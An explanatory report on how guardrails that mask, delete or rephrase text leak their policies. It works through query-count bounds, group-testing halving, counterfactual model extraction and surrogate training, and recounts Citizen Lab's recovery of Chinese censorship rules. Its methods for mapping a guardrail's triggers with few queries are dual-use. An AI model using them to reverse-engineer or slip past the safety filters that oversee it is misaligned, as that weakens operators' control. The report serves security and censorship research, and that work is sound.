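# What rewriting guardrails reveal to people who probe them

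## What is a rewriting guardrail, and what can a user see of its edits?

A guardrail is a component outside or around an AI model that checks the model's inputs or outputs against a policy and acts on them. The policy determines which content counts as harmful. It can be a list of banned words or the criteria that a classifier has learned from labelled examples. Many guardrails refuse questions that fail the check and return a stock apology. Others edit the text and let the result through. They may mask a name, cut a sentence, replace a swear word with a milder one, or reword a whole request.

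A guardrail's edits unintentionally show what it acted on to anyone who can compare the original text with the edited version. With enough comparisons, the guardrail serves as an oracle, which is the computer science term for a system that answers queries about a secret without showing the secret itself. Here, the secret is the guardrail's policy. Probing means sending many queries to learn that policy rather than to get answers.

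The usual definitions of a guardrail cover both refusing and editing. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) describes a guardrail as an algorithm that determines "if and how" to act on a model's inputs and outputs, including by stopping an input or adapting an output. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails against attempts to bypass a model's safety training, describes an external layer that typically inspects prompts before they reach the model or answers before they reach the user. A rewriting guardrail returns an altered version of the content, whereas a blocking guardrail either passes it unchanged or withholds all of it.

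### The model drafts, the guardrail edits

Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, and Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, both write the deployed system as two steps:

y = f(x)

y′ = g(y)

Here x is the prompt, f is the model, y is the answer it drafts, g is the guardrail and y′ is the text that reaches the user. According to Yao and colleagues, g can mask words, substitute spans of text and reject content outright, among other things. On the input side, the guardrail first turns the prompt x into x′ = g(x), and the model then answers x′.

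For a blocking guardrail, g can be written with a risk score S(y) and a threshold τ, which is how Kumar and colleagues describe the large providers' moderation services. The user gets y if S(y) is at or below τ, and nothing otherwise. The threshold sets the decision boundary between content the guardrail accepts and content it acts on. Customers can sometimes change the threshold. According to IBM's *Filtering foundation model content with AI guardrails*, its filter for hate, abuse and profanity scores each sentence, and the customer sets the threshold anywhere from 0.0 to 1.0. Lower thresholds catch more harmful text but also flag more harmless text.

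*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) uses a more abstract model, in which a policy is a set of forbidden strings and a guard is a computable function that returns 1 to block an output and 0 to pass it. A rewriting guardrail does not fit this model because it returns a changed text. The user may then be able to see the trigger, which is the smallest piece of content that makes the guardrail act.

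A park's chatbot might write a harmless answer such as "The trail is open until six. Watch out for the damn geese." The policy forbids swearing. The guardrail could do any of five things.

| Action | What the visitor receives | What differs from the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Sorry, I can't help with that. | Everything |
| Mask | The trail is open until six. Watch out for the #### geese. | One word |
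| Delete a sentence | The trail is open until six. | Six words |
| Substitute a phrase | The trail is open until six. Watch out for the pesky geese. | One word, with a replacement |
| Regenerate the answer | You can walk the trail until 6 p.m. Keep your distance from the geese. | Most of the wording |

If the visitor also had the draft, masking would identify the swear word as the problem. Deletion would leave six candidates, so the visitor couldn't rule out a policy about geese. Substitution would identify the swear word and also give an example of what the policy accepts. After regeneration, the missing swear word would not stand out, because the harmless phrase "watch out" would be missing too.

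Real software offers much the same options. Guardrails AI's *OnFail Actions*, part of the manual for an open-source toolkit, shows what several settings do with the phrase "damn you!". FIX returns "you!". FILTER and REFRAIN return an empty response, while NOOP returns the phrase unchanged and logs the failure. REASK sends the phrase back to a model for another try, with an error message that names two forbidden words, only one of which is in the phrase. The user doesn't see this message, which helps a developer who wants to keep the word list private.

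### Why edit at all?

The case for editing an answer instead of blocking it is that editing can do less damage when a guardrail misfires, though it doesn't make misfires rarer. Guardrails misfire on medical and legal questions, which share much of their vocabulary with harmful ones. Kuamr and colleagues measure the damage in two ways: as the rate at which a guardrail rejects safe content, and as the expected loss of value between the draft y and the delivered text y′, E[U(y) − U(y′)], where U is a score for usefulness. If a guardrail misfires on one phrase in a long answer, blocking loses the whole of U(y), while editing loses only what that phrase was worth, provided the rest still makes sense without it.

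Amer and colleagues give a reason to think that better engineering will not always remove the misfires. They prove that if a model can produce any string, and no algorithm can decide which strings the policy forbids, then a guard that blocks every forbidden output also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. The theorem counts strings and, as they point out, sets no lower bound on the average error, so it cannot show that needless refusals are common. The theorem also applies to rewriting guardrails, since they too have to identify the text to change.

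Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) makes a more practical case for rewriting, though it concerns chat between human players of online games rather than a model's answers. Roblox's filter used to replace offending text with hash marks, so if a player swore while warning a friend about a monster, the friend saw only hash marks. The filter now rephrases profanity, changing "Hurry tf up!" to "Hurry up!", and notifies everyone in the chat of the change. The sender still faces the usual consequences for repeated swearing.

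Roblox wants players to learn from the edit, which shows the sender what the rules forbid and shows everyone what they allow. In earlier experiments, warnings and time-outs in text chat cut the number of filtered messages by 5%. This gave the company reason to expect some effect, though the figure doesn't cover rephrasing. Roblox therefore reveals information about its policy on purpose, and a person mapping the filter gets the same information as a teenager learning to be polite.

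Some designs mix the two approaches. The guardrail in *Carolina Guide* (2026), an assistant for questions about academic policy, corrects minor violations in a draft answer and rejects drafts with major ones. Its developers complain that strict guardrails produce "dead-end refusals" when a legitimate question contains an out-of-scope term, so they offer the user a reworded question to click on. They leave it to future studies to test whether this helps users.

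Editing can also fail in a way that blocking cannot, because the edited text may still be harmful. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard model that scores a text twice, once assuming it is safe and once assuming it is unsafe, and compares how well each assumption accounts for the words. Because the score builds up word by word, it also shows which parts of the text are risky, and a rewriting step can start there. On average, the pipeline turned 60.7% of unsafe prompts into safe ones. A service that relied on it would still need to catch the rest, presumably by blocking them.

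Commercial products mostly let the customer choose whether to block or mask text. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters*, from the manual for Amazon's model-hosting service Bedrock, lists three options for each type of personal data: block the whole text, mask the item with a tag such as {NAME}, or only report it. Customers can choose different options for prompts and responses. AWS suggests blocking for general questions about public documents and masking for summaries of customer-service conversations, which are still useful without names. Cloudera's *Content filters in Guardrails* describes the same two settings, MASK and BLOCK, for both individual keywords and types of data. In OpenAI's *Contains PII*, masking is the default and blocking is optional, but masking works only on what the user types, so developers have to use blocking to keep personal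 data out of the model's answers.

According to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, Bedrock can mask only sensitive information. It can block or report violent or hateful text but cannot edit it. Much commercial masking therefore hides details such as names and phone numbers, and AWS publishes the list of data types it covers. IBM's filter does edit harmful text. It replaces flagged output with the notice "[Potentially harmful text removed]" and rejects flagged input whole, although IBM elsewhere describes sentence-by-sentence replacement for prompts too. A leak found in such a filter would not apply to Bedrock's harm filters, which make no edits to compare.

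### When a user holds both versions

To compare the original content with a rewriting guardrail's edited version, a user needs both. Many users never get both.

When the guardrail edits the input, the user has the original but may not see the edited version. Roblox shows it on the screen, and some image generators return the reworded prompt along with the picture. A chatbot may pass the edited prompt to the model and show only the reply. LiteLLM, software that passes requests on to models, can put the real names back into the reply after the model has worked with placeholders, so the user sees no trace of the edit.

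When a guardrail edits the output, the user sees only the edited version. The simplest way to work out what the original said is to have supplied the text. Someone who asks for a translation of a paragraph knows roughly what the result should contain and can notice a missing sentence. Some guardrails also accept text directly, with no model involved. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026) gives the example "Hi, my name is Zaid. Which car brand is reliable?" With masking, the guardrail returns the same sentences with {NAME} in place of Zaid. In a second example, the guardrail also treats cars as a banned topic and returns a canned message.

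In both examples, the calling application also receives the type of each match and the matched text itself. AWS says it returns the original value so that the application can use the result for its own logic. An end user sees only what the developer chooses to display.

A user may also have read the original before it disappeared. Chatbots commonly send an answer in chunks while the model is still writing. Bedrock by default holds each chunk until the guardrail has scanned it, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026). In an optional faster mode, it sends chunks immediately and scans them in the background, so the user may see inappropriate text before the scan catches up and blocks the rest. Bedrock does not support masking in that mode, so the user sees the answer cut off rather than edited. Other chatbots display a whole answer before withdrawing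 it.

Failing that, the user can look for a similar answer that no guardrail has edited, for instance from a copy of the same model that runs without one. The comparison is only approximate, because language models choose their words partly at random and two answers to the same question differ even when both are unedited. A sentence missing from one answer is therefore little evidence of editing unless it is missing repeatedly.

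### Leaks about the rules and leaks about the content

Policy leakage is information about the guardrail's rules that reaches the person querying it. Content leakage is information about the removed material that someone can infer from the edited version. When Zaid typed his own name and got {NAME} back, he learned that the guardrail masks names, but he learned nothing about the removed word because he already knew it. A colleague who receives only the masked message knows that a name was removed and may be able to guess whose from the rest of the text. In the notation above, policy leakage is what someone can infer about g from pairs (y, y′), and content leakage is what someone can infer about y from y′. Policy leakage can make the removed content easier to infer, because a reader who knows which kinds of thing g removes has fewer possibilities to consider.

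Refusals also reveal policy. LiteLLM's sample error message for a blocked request includes the type of data found, a US social security number, and the name of the guardrail that found it. A refusal this detailed can reveal more than a subtle edit, so how much more a user learns from an edit depends partly on the refusal it replaces. Wang and colleagues raise a similar concern about guardrails that explain their verdicts, warning that greater interpretability might enable new kinds of attack.

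The rest of this report assumes the attacker described by Yao and colleagues, who can submit prompts, read the edited outputs and use public datasets, but cannot see the parameters of the model or the guardrail, the policy rules or the system's architecture. The operator may audit queries and cut off an account that looks malicious. Yao and colleagues give the attacker two motives. One is reconnaissance, learning how the guardrail works and what its rules are, which they expect to make later attacks easier. The other is theft, in which the attacker trains a surrogate, a copy of the guardrail built from its observed responses. A developer who reads Bedrock's traces can see more than this attacker, and so can anyone who downloads an open guard model and runs it on their own machine, where no operator audits the queries.

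## How much more does an edit reveal than a refusal?

An edit usually reveals more than a refusal because it can take many more forms. A blocking guardrail can only allow or refuse, so each response carries at most one bit, the information in a yes-or-no answer. A guardrail that masks words has a different possible response to a 1,000-word passage for every combination of words it could mask.

Suppose the passage contains 1,000 different words and exactly five are triggers, each of which sets off the guardrail on its own. A prober who knows this much, but has no idea which five they are, faces

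C(1000, 5) = (1000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) / 120 ≈ 8.25 trillion

possible sets. However well the prober chooses the queries, 42 yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2⁴² sets, about 4.4 trillion, which is too few. Forty-three answers can distinguish 8.8 trillion. The prober therefore needs at least 43 queries to be sure of finding the triggers in a blocking guardrail. If the guardrail masks exactly the triggers, one query is enough.

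### Finding five words by trial and error

The minimum of 43 comes from counting alone, so it doesn't guarantee that any strategy gets close to it, but for word lists one does. The problem has the same form as group testing, which began in the 1940s when the US Army was screening recruits for syphilis. *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019) recounts how Robert Dorfman proposed mixing blood samples from many soldiers and testing the mixture. A negative result would clear everyone in the pool. In the same way, if a blocking guardrail passes a chunk of text, every word in the chunk is harmless.

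Dorfman's method needs at most about 2√(nk) tests to find k infected people among n. Finding five triggers in 1,000 words the same way would take at most about 141 queries. The prober first submits about 71 chunks of 14 words, then submits each word in the blocked chunks separately.

Repeated halving takes fewer queries. The prober splits the passage into five parts of 200 words and submits each one. If the guardrail blocks a part, the prober submits half of it. If that half passes, the other half must contain a trigger. Eight halvings narrow 200 words to one, and the prober then removes that word and checks whether the rest of the part passes. Finding all five triggers takes at most 50 queries: 40 for the halving, five for the initial submissions and five for the checks after each removal.

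Stopping early greatly reduces the chance of finding every trigger. Aldridge and colleagues show that the chance of success after T tests is at most 2ᵀ / C(n, k). With 40 queries, even the best strategy finds all five triggers at most 13% of the time.

The masked passage gives the prober 1,000 yes-or-no answers at once, one for each word. The advantage therefore also holds for a longer word list. If a guardrail bans 500 words from a vocabulary of 100,000, a prober could test the whole vocabulary against a masking guardrail in 100 passages of 1,000 words. By the same counting argument, the prober would need more than 3,800 queries against a blocking guardrail.

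These figures treat every set of words as equally likely, but any real prober would rule out words like "the". If the prober can narrow the five triggers down to 50 suspicious words, about 2.1 million sets remain and the minimum drops from 43 queries to 22, which is half the reduction that the mask would give.

A detailed refusal can exceed the one-bit limit. If it names which of eight categories the text violated, the guardrail has nine possible responses, counting a pass, so each response can carry up to 3.2 bits.

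### When the count is far too optimistic

Some policies take far more yes-or-no queries to identify than the bit count suggests. In learning theory, a membership query asks whether an item belongs to an unknown set, and submitting a text to a blocking guardrail is a membership query about the set of forbidden texts. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, describes the answer as "one bit of information" and considers a set that contains a single string of n binary digits. Counting bits gives a minimum of n queries, but each wrong guess eliminates only one string, so the search can take 2ⁿ − 1. For a string of 20 digits, that is 1,048,575 queries instead of 20. Group testing avoids this problem for forbidden words because one passage can test many words at once, but when a policy forbids one exact string, each query can test only one candidate.

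Angluin also shows how a more informative answer can end the search immediately. In a superset query, the learner proposes a set and asks whether it contains the whole secret set. If it doesn't, the learner receives a counterexample, a member of the secret set missing from the proposal. When the secret set has only one member, the counterexample must be that member.

A mask reveals less than that, because it can cover only words already in the text. If the policy forbids one exact string, the guardrail makes no edit until that string appears, and at that point a refusal would reveal just as much. Edits help a prober who can already find text that the guardrail acts on, but they do little to help someone find a rare trigger.

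### An edit as a counterfactual explanation

Masking is a special case of a more general leak. Researchers often explain automated decisions with counterfactual explanations, which are versions of an input, as close as possible to the original, that would have received a different decision. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that the same application with a higher income would have succeeded. When a guardrail changes a text just enough to make it acceptable, the result is also a counterfactual explanation, even if nobody intended it as one.

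The simplest case shows why this reveals so much. Suppose a guardrail rates each text for insults, a, and threats, b, and acts when

3a + 4b − 10 > 0.

The prober doesn't know the numbers 3, 4 and 10. A text rated (6, 8) scores 18 + 32 − 10 = 40, so the guardrail acts. The decision boundary is the line 3a + 4b = 10, and the shortest path from a point to a line meets the line at a right angle. Here that path runs in the direction (3, 4), which is the direction of the weights. Moving the text by (3, 4) lowers its score by 3 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 25, so removing all 40 points takes 40/25 = 1.6 such moves. The nearest acceptable text is therefore

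(6, 8) − 1.6 × (3, 4) = (1.2, 1.6).

The prober, who has both versions, subtracts one from the other and gets (4.8, 6.4), which gives the ratio of the weights, 3 to 4. The edited text lies on the boundary, and 4.8 × 1.2 + 6.4 × 1.6 = 16, so the boundary must be 4.8a + 6.4b = 16. Dividing by 1.6 gives 3a + 4b = 10. One before-and-after pair is therefore enough to predict every decision the guardrail will make. The prober still can't work out the scores, because doubling all three numbers in the rule would change the scores but none of the decisions.

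With refusals alone, the prober could pick an accepted point and a rejected one and repeatedly halve the gap between them. Ten queries locate a boundary point to within about a thousandth of the starting gap. Two boundary points determine a line, so finding it approximately takes about 20 queries. With 1,000 ratings instead of two, the prober would need 1,000 boundary points and roughly 10,000 queries.

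Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, prove that one counterfactual recovers a linear boundary with any number of features, provided that "nearest" refers to a smooth measure of distance such as ordinary straight-line distance. If distance instead means the sum of the separate changes, the smallest edit may alter a single feature, and their method needs p + 1 counterfactuals for p features. In the example, the edit would lower only b, by 10, giving (6, −2). The prober would learn one point on the boundary and that threats weigh at least as much as insults, but not the ratio of the weights. A text also can't contain a negative amount of threat, which limits how far the geometry applies to language.

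Edits to text look more like this second kind of distance, because deleting one word leaves the others unchanged. With 1,000 features, the prober would need 1,001 edits instead of one. That is still about 90% fewer queries than the roughly 10,000 needed with refusals, but far from the 10,000-fold reduction in the straight-line case.

### Corrections to strings

Otto and colleagues assume features that vary continuously and without limits, and they caution that their results may not carry over to categories or binary data. Text is made of separate symbols, so an older result about strings may be a better guide. *Learning Balls of Strings from Edit Corrections* (Becerra-Bonache, de la Higuera and colleagues, 2008) studies a learner who submits strings to an oracle. The oracle answers yes if the string belongs to a secret set. Otherwise, it returns a member of the set that can be reached from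 the submitted string with the fewest character insertions, deletions and replacements.

Their secret sets are "balls", each containing every string within a certain number of edits (the radius) of a central string. They prove that without corrections, the number of queries a learner needs can grow exponentially with the length of the central string, even if the learner can also propose complete answers and receive counterexamples. With corrections, the number grows only linearly, as long as the radius is no larger than that length.

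The exponential gap is misleading for guardrails because most of the difficulty is in finding a first member of the ball. Becerra-Bonache and colleagues note that a learner who starts with one member can learn the ball with a polynomial number of yes-or-no queries. Someone probing a guardrail can easily find acceptable text, such as "Good morning". Edits therefore shorten a search that is already feasible with refusals.

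The same paper shows, however, that learning a set recognised by a finite automaton (a simple machine that reads a string one symbol at a time) can take exponentially many queries, even with perfect corrections. The proof uses sets that contain every string except one. These correspond to the earlier guardrail with a single forbidden string, where almost every query is answered "yes" and so gets no correction.

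### Copying models from their explanations

Learned classifiers seldom have boundaries as simple as lines or balls. The best evidence about more complicated models comes from experiments in which researchers used a model's explanations to copy it.

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) uses gradients to reconstruct models. Gradients measure how quickly a model's output changes with each input, and software that highlights the important parts of an image often relies on them. For a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, so one query reveals the whole model except a constant offset.

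They also analysed a small neural network with d inputs and one layer of h hidden units, each of which is either on or off for a given input. The gradient changes only when a unit switches. The prober searches along a line through the input space for a point where the gradient jumps. The size and direction of the jump reveal one unit's weights, except for their sign, which later queries determine. Recovering the whole network takes on the order of h log h gradient queries, compared with at least on the order of d × h ordinary queries. The proof assumes that no unit's weights are a linear combination of the others'.

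In their experiments, a copy of a network that reads handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 ordinary ones. Gradients also cut the number of queries at least a hundredfold for the same design trained on small colour photographs, but only about tenfold for two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18. They helped very little when the researchers tried to copy VGG11 using a ResNet-18. A prober rarely knows what kind of model a guardrail uses, so the smaller reductions are probably more realistic.

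A guardrail's edits should help a prober less than gradients did, because a gradient gives a number for every input, while a mask shows only which words were removed. But a refusal also reveals less than the ordinary queries in these experiments, which returned the model's numerical output. That difference should increase the advantage of edits over refusals.

Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, tested something closer to an edit. Their target models made yes-or-no predictions from tables of personal records, such as whether someone in the US census earned more than $50,000. For each query, the attacker received the prediction and an altered version of the record that would have received the opposite prediction, then trained a surrogate model on both. Each query therefore gave the attacker an example from both sides of the model's decision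 boundary. The researchers measured fidelity, the share of test cases on which the surrogate and the original agreed.

| Dataset | Fidelity with 250 counterfactual queries | Fidelity with labels only |
|---|---|---|
| US census incomes | about 92% | 81% (8,059 queries) |
| Reoffending in Florida | 90–91% | 71–85% (1,192 queries) |
| Credit-card defaults in Taiwan | about 98% | 89% (4,948 queries) |

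The census comparison probably overstates the advantage of counterfactuals. About 76% of the people in that dataset earn $50,000 or less, and the surrogate trained on labels alone was right 76% of the time, which it could have matched by giving that answer for everyone. Training the labels-only surrogate better might have narrowed the gap. Still, the high fidelities show that a few hundred counterfactuals can be enough to copy a small model well.

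The attacker in this table could draw queries from the same population as the model's training data. When the attacker instead made up census records at random, fidelity after 1,000 queries was 84–86%, down from about 95%. People who probe guardrails are between these two cases, because they know what ordinary language looks like but not which examples the developer used for training.

Later work has extended the theory to boundaries of other shapes. Otto and colleagues report that Dissanayake and Dutta showed in 2024 how to approximate smoothly curved convex boundaries from counterfactuals, and that Khouna and colleagues reconstructed decision trees exactly in 2025. None of these studies used a text guardrail.

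### What an edit can leave hidden

Every calculation so far assumes the prober has some help that a real guardrail might not provide. In the linear example, the prober could read the ratings a and b. In practice, a user sees only the words, not the hundreds or thousands of internal numbers the classifier turns them into. A user who learns that a sentence became acceptable still doesn't know which of those numbers changed.

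A guardrail's treatment of a word can also depend on context. A sensible one would pass "kill the process" in a programming question but mask "kill" in "kill the neighbours". From that mask, the prober learns how the guardrail treats that phrase, but can't conclude that the word is always banned. Group testing also fails when context matters, because it requires that a chunk be blocked exactly when it contains a bad word, whatever the other words are.

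Even a mild dependence on context reduces what a mask reveals. Suppose the guardrail acts on one particular pair of words that are harmless apart. A passage of 1,000 words contains 499,500 pairs. If the guardrail masks one word of the pair, any of the other 999 words could still be its partner. The prober has learned about nine of the 19 bits needed to identify the pair. Further queries could find the partner, but a single query is no longer enough.

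The calculations also assume that edits are as small as possible. Becerra-Bonache and colleagues simulated an oracle whose corrections were sometimes larger than necessary. When 90% of the corrections were perfect, the average excess was only about a tenth of an edit, but the learner identified only about 75% of the secret balls exactly. When half the corrections were perfect, it identified about 15%.

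Exact recovery is a demanding standard, though. When the learner missed on balls whose centre length and radius added up to 200, its centre was on average fewer than three edits from the true one. For balls with long centres and small radii, a local search afterwards raised exact recovery from 12% to 86% at an accuracy of 60%. A prober who wants a general idea of a policy can tolerate sloppy edits much better than one who wants the exact rule. The census experiments also support this, since the software that produced the counterfactuals didn't guarantee the smallest change. To flip one low-income prediction, it suggested a doctorate and $33,703 in capital gains.

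Overshooting by a fixed amount protects even less. If every edit goes past the boundary by the same known distance, the direction of the edit is unchanged, and Otto and colleagues show that the prober needs only one more yes-or-no query in the straight-line case. Unpredictable overshoot hinders the prober more.

### Measuring policy leakage

The length of an edited answer says little about the leak. A rewritten page takes thousands of bits to store, but most of them describe the trail, the recipe or whatever else the page is about. The right measure counts only the bits that reduce the prober's uncertainty about the policy. Information theory calls this quantity mutual information. If P is the policy, as uncertain as it is to the prober, and R is the guardrail's response to a chosen query, then

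I(P; R) = H(P) − H(P | R).

H stands for entropy, which is uncertainty measured in bits. When all possibilities are equally likely, entropy is the base-2 logarithm of their number. H(P) is the uncertainty before the response, and H(P | R) is the average uncertainty after it. Aldridge and colleagues judge group-testing strategies similarly, by dividing the entropy of the unknown set by the number of tests.

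For the passage with five triggers, H(P) is log₂(8.25 trillion), or 42.9 bits. The table shows how much of this a prober learns from each of four responses to the whole passage. It assumes that the passage has 50 sentences of 20 words, that the triggers are in five different sentences, and that a rephrasing changes the five triggers and 595 other words chosen at random.

| Response | Sets of triggers still possible | Bits learned |
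|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 8.25 trillion | 0 |
| Rephrase, changing 600 words | 637 billion | 3.7 |
| Delete five sentences | 3.2 million | 21.3 |
| Mask the five triggers | 1 | 42.9 |

The refusal reveals zero bits because the prober knew that the passage contained triggers and expected it to be refused. A pass-or-block response reveals at most one bit on average, and only if both outcomes are equally likely. If the prober thinks there is a 1% chance that the guardrail will block a text, the response reveals 0.08 bits on average. Good probing strategies therefore use queries whose outcome is hard to predict.

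Rephrasing the full passage removes most of the advantage that an edit gives the prober over a refusal, but the prober can regain some of it if the guardrail writes a new rephrasing each time. A trigger disappears every time, while a harmless word in this example changes with a probability of about 60%. After 14 rephrasings of the same passage, on average fewer than one harmless word would have changed in every one. Fourteen queries is more than the single query needed when the guardrail masks the trigger, but about a third of the minimum needed when it refuses. A guardrail that always rephrased a given passage the same way would give the prober nothing new to compare.

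Randomness has the same effect. The formula can also be written as I(P; R) = H(R) − H(R | P), where the last term is the part of the response that would still be unpredictable to someone who knew the policy. If a guardrail picks at random among 1,024 equally good wordings, the choice adds ten bits to the response but none to the leak. Noise also reduces how much refusals reveal. If a pass-or-block answer is wrong one time in ten, it carries at most 0.53 bits, and the minimum for finding the five triggers rises from 43 queries to about 81.

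Mutual information is easy to calculate for an invented word list and very hard for a real guardrail, because the calculation requires every possible policy and its probability. Nobody has these for a neural classifier. Experimenters instead report what a particular prober recovered, such as the number of rules or the fidelity of a surrogate. Those results set a lower limit on the leak, since a more skilful prober might have learned more from the same responses.

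## What has been recovered from services that silently delete text?

Some of the largest sets of filter rules that outsiders have recovered come from research on censorship in China. Search engines, social networks and translation services there must hide prohibited political and religious material, and many remove it and return the rest without telling the user. Researchers have probed Chinese filters since at least 2007, when the ConceptDoppler project started from 12 topics and found 122 keywords that the national firewall blocked. That figure comes from Lantern, an online digest of censorship research that uses a language model to extract its entries from papers.

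These researchers probe to publish the rules, because users otherwise have little chance of learning what a service withholds from them. An operator who saw only the queries could hardly tell such a researcher from the attacker Yao and colleagues describe.

### Five translation services

Deleted text is easier to recover from translation services because the user already has the original. *Chinese AI champion iFlytek censors politically sensitive terms on its translation app*, in the South China Morning Post, describes an early case in which the app's Android version translated spoken queries but left out words such as "Tiananmen" and "independence", and the name of China's president, Xi Jinping. Because the deletions were so small, a user who noticed one could also tell what had triggered it.

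*Lost in Translation* (Ruo, Knockel and Reichert, 2024), a study from the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, examined four Chinese services (Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Youdao) and Microsoft's Bing Translate. It found more than 10,000 unique rules, and Lantern puts the total at 11,634. All five services omitted text, and only Alibaba notified the user, with the error message "Query csi check not pass".

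The services differ in how much they remove. Ruo and colleagues report that a trigger typically removes a line, a sentence or the whole translation. In *Microsoft Bing's censorship in China is even "more extreme" than Chinese companies'* (Chiu, 2024), Knockel says that Bing's competitors delete only the offending sentences, while Bing always returns nothing when triggered. Tencent usually drops a sentence, but 15 ways of writing Xi's name, including nicknames and spellings in the Latin alphabet, made it blank the entire output, according to Lantern.

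The translation services also differ in which text they check. Alibaba and Bing scan only the text the user submits. Baidu and Tencent apply one set of rules to both the submitted text and the translation, and Youdao has a separate set for each. Checking both makes probing a little harder, because a word in either the original or the translation could have caused a sentence to go missing.

Lantern reports that in a random sample of 286 recovered rules, the vast majority concerned dissidents, party leaders, the Tiananmen Square massacre, the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong and criticism of the government. Only one concerned erotic content. The researchers concluded that the censors either didn't expect anyone to audit the rules or no longer cared whether their political purpose was obvious.

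### From a missing result to a rule

A prober who notices missing text still has to work out which words caused the deletion. *Missing Links* (Knockel, Kato and Dirks, 2023), a study of search engines, gives the fullest account of how to do this. It covers eight platforms, including Baidu, the microblogging site Weibo, the shopping site Jingdong and Microsoft's search engine Bing.

An empty page of search results may mean either censorship or that nothing matched, a difficulty that translation doesn't have. The researchers avoided this ambiguity by using queries that should always return something. On Bing, they searched for pages containing either the word "microsoft" or the text under test. Plenty of pages contain "microsoft", so if Bing returned none, the tested text must have triggered the filter.

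Many platforms censor only partially, showing results from approved sources such as state media and hiding the others. To detect this, the researchers limited the same query to microsoft.com, a site unlikely to be on any approved list. If the ordinary query returned results and the limited one didn't, the platform was censoring partially. Of 18,863 names of well-known people, 1,054 were censored by at least one platform. For 449 of those 1,054 names, the researchers saw only partial censorship, which a study that looked only for empty pages would have missed.

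Once a text had set off the filter, a program used repeated halving, much as in group testing, to find the last character of a forbidden keyword and then the first. Each search takes about six queries for a text of 64 characters. The program then tested the keyword alone. If it passed, the rule had to require another word too, and the program searched for that word. One rule on Baidu required "arrest warrant", "Putin" and "Xi Jinping" to appear together.

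Guessing the trigger from the text alone is unreliable. Knockel and colleagues explain that Weibo censored the word "potato" because it contains "pot", slang for marijuana. A journalist who noticed the censorship had connected it with a Chinese nickname for Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, who had just argued with Xi in public. The researchers also found that Baidu's question-and-answer site censored a South Korean band called FLAVOR because its name contains "AV", short for adult video.

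The method needs few enough messages to be used on a large scale. Xiong and Knockel (2019), in *An Efficient Method to Determine which Combination of Keywords Triggered Automatic Filtering*, developed an earlier version for the messaging app WeChat, which withholds a censored message entirely. According to Lantern, finding the rule behind a censored news article took 35 messages on average, compared with 343 for the previous method. The previous method also gave the wrong answer in 44% of test cases, mainly because it overlooked keywords that appeared more than once.

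The search study's main experiment used 505,903 keywords that researchers had already found on other Chinese blocklists. The team joined them into one long text, submitted it piece by piece, and found 60,774 unique rules across seven of the eight platforms. They could not finish testing the eighth, the video app Douyin, because it kept banning their software.

That total is a lower limit, because a search that starts from known blocklists tends to miss rules unlike those researchers have already seen. When the team began testing news articles as well, it found another 4,438 rules on the search engine Sogou in three months. Some were clearly new because they referred to events of those months, but for many others, the researchers couldn't tell whether Sogou had just added the rule or they had just noticed it.

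### Did finer deletion make the rules cheaper to find?

By the calculations in the previous section, a prober should need fewer queries to find a trigger when a service deletes one sentence than when it blanks the page, but the published results don't test this. Citizen Lab's published program for finding triggers, *censored keyword isolation*, accepts only "true" or "false" as the answer to each query, so it treats a missing sentence and a blank page alike. The rules Lantern quotes from the translation study are in the format this program produces, with keywords joined by plus signs, which suggests the researchers used it or something similar. If so, they discarded the extra information that finer deletion gave them.

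The number of rules found on each service isn't a reliable comparison either, because both the policies and the limits on testing differ. The search study found 559 partial-censorship rules on Baidu containing the character for Xi's surname. Bing had only one, but it covered every query containing that character and so censored more searches than all of Baidu's combined. The researchers could fit 80 characters into a query on Jingdong, but only about 20 Chinese characters into one on Weibo.

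Tencent's service allows the closest thing to a fair comparison, since it sometimes deletes a sentence and sometimes blanks the page. But every trigger known to blank the page is a form of Xi's name, which is the first thing anyone would try, so those rules would be easy to find however the service responded.

A fair test would apply one policy to the same texts twice, once deleting individual sentences and once blanking the whole page, and count the queries needed to recover each rule. Without such a test, the argument that rules can be isolated with fewer queries when deletion is finer remains theoretical.

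There is better evidence that a partial response can reveal things a total one cannot. Each search engine that censors partially keeps lists of approved websites, and Baidu applies different lists to different rules. Knockel and colleagues tested what happens when one query triggers two rules with different lists. The table shows a Baidu case involving Li Keqiang, then China's premier, and Situ Hua, a Hong Kong democracy campaigner better known as Szeto Wah.

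| Names in the query | Does Baidu allow results from baidu.com? | Does it allow results from mofcom.gov.cn? |
|---|---|---|
| Li Keqiang | Yes | No |
| Situ Hua | No | Yes |
| Both, in either order | Yes | No |

Li's list applies whichever name comes first. The researchers infer that Baidu checks its rules in order and stops at the first match, so the rule about Li must come earlier in Baidu's file. With enough pairs, a prober could reconstruct part of the file's order. That order could help date the rules and show which companies copied their blocklists from one another, since two lists might share many rules by chance but are very unlikely to have them in the same order. The order would have stayed hidden if Baidu had returned an empty page for both names. Bing used the same approved list for every name tested, so its results don't reveal any such order.

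Censorship notices vary in a similar way. *An Analysis of Chinese Search Engine Filtering* (2011) found that Yahoo's Chinese site warned on every page that some results might be missing, so a prober couldn't use the warning to work out which searches were filtered. Google's Chinese site showed its notice only for some searches, so the notice was a clue that those searches were filtered.

### Rules that nobody wrote

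The halving method assumes that a filter acts whenever certain words are present, but some of the "rules" it found make little sense if so. One from Youdao is the Chinese character for "snail" repeated six times, followed by several unrelated characters. According to Lantern, such sequences consistently triggered censorship although no human would have written them, and the study cites them as evidence of a learned classifier working alongside a keyword list.

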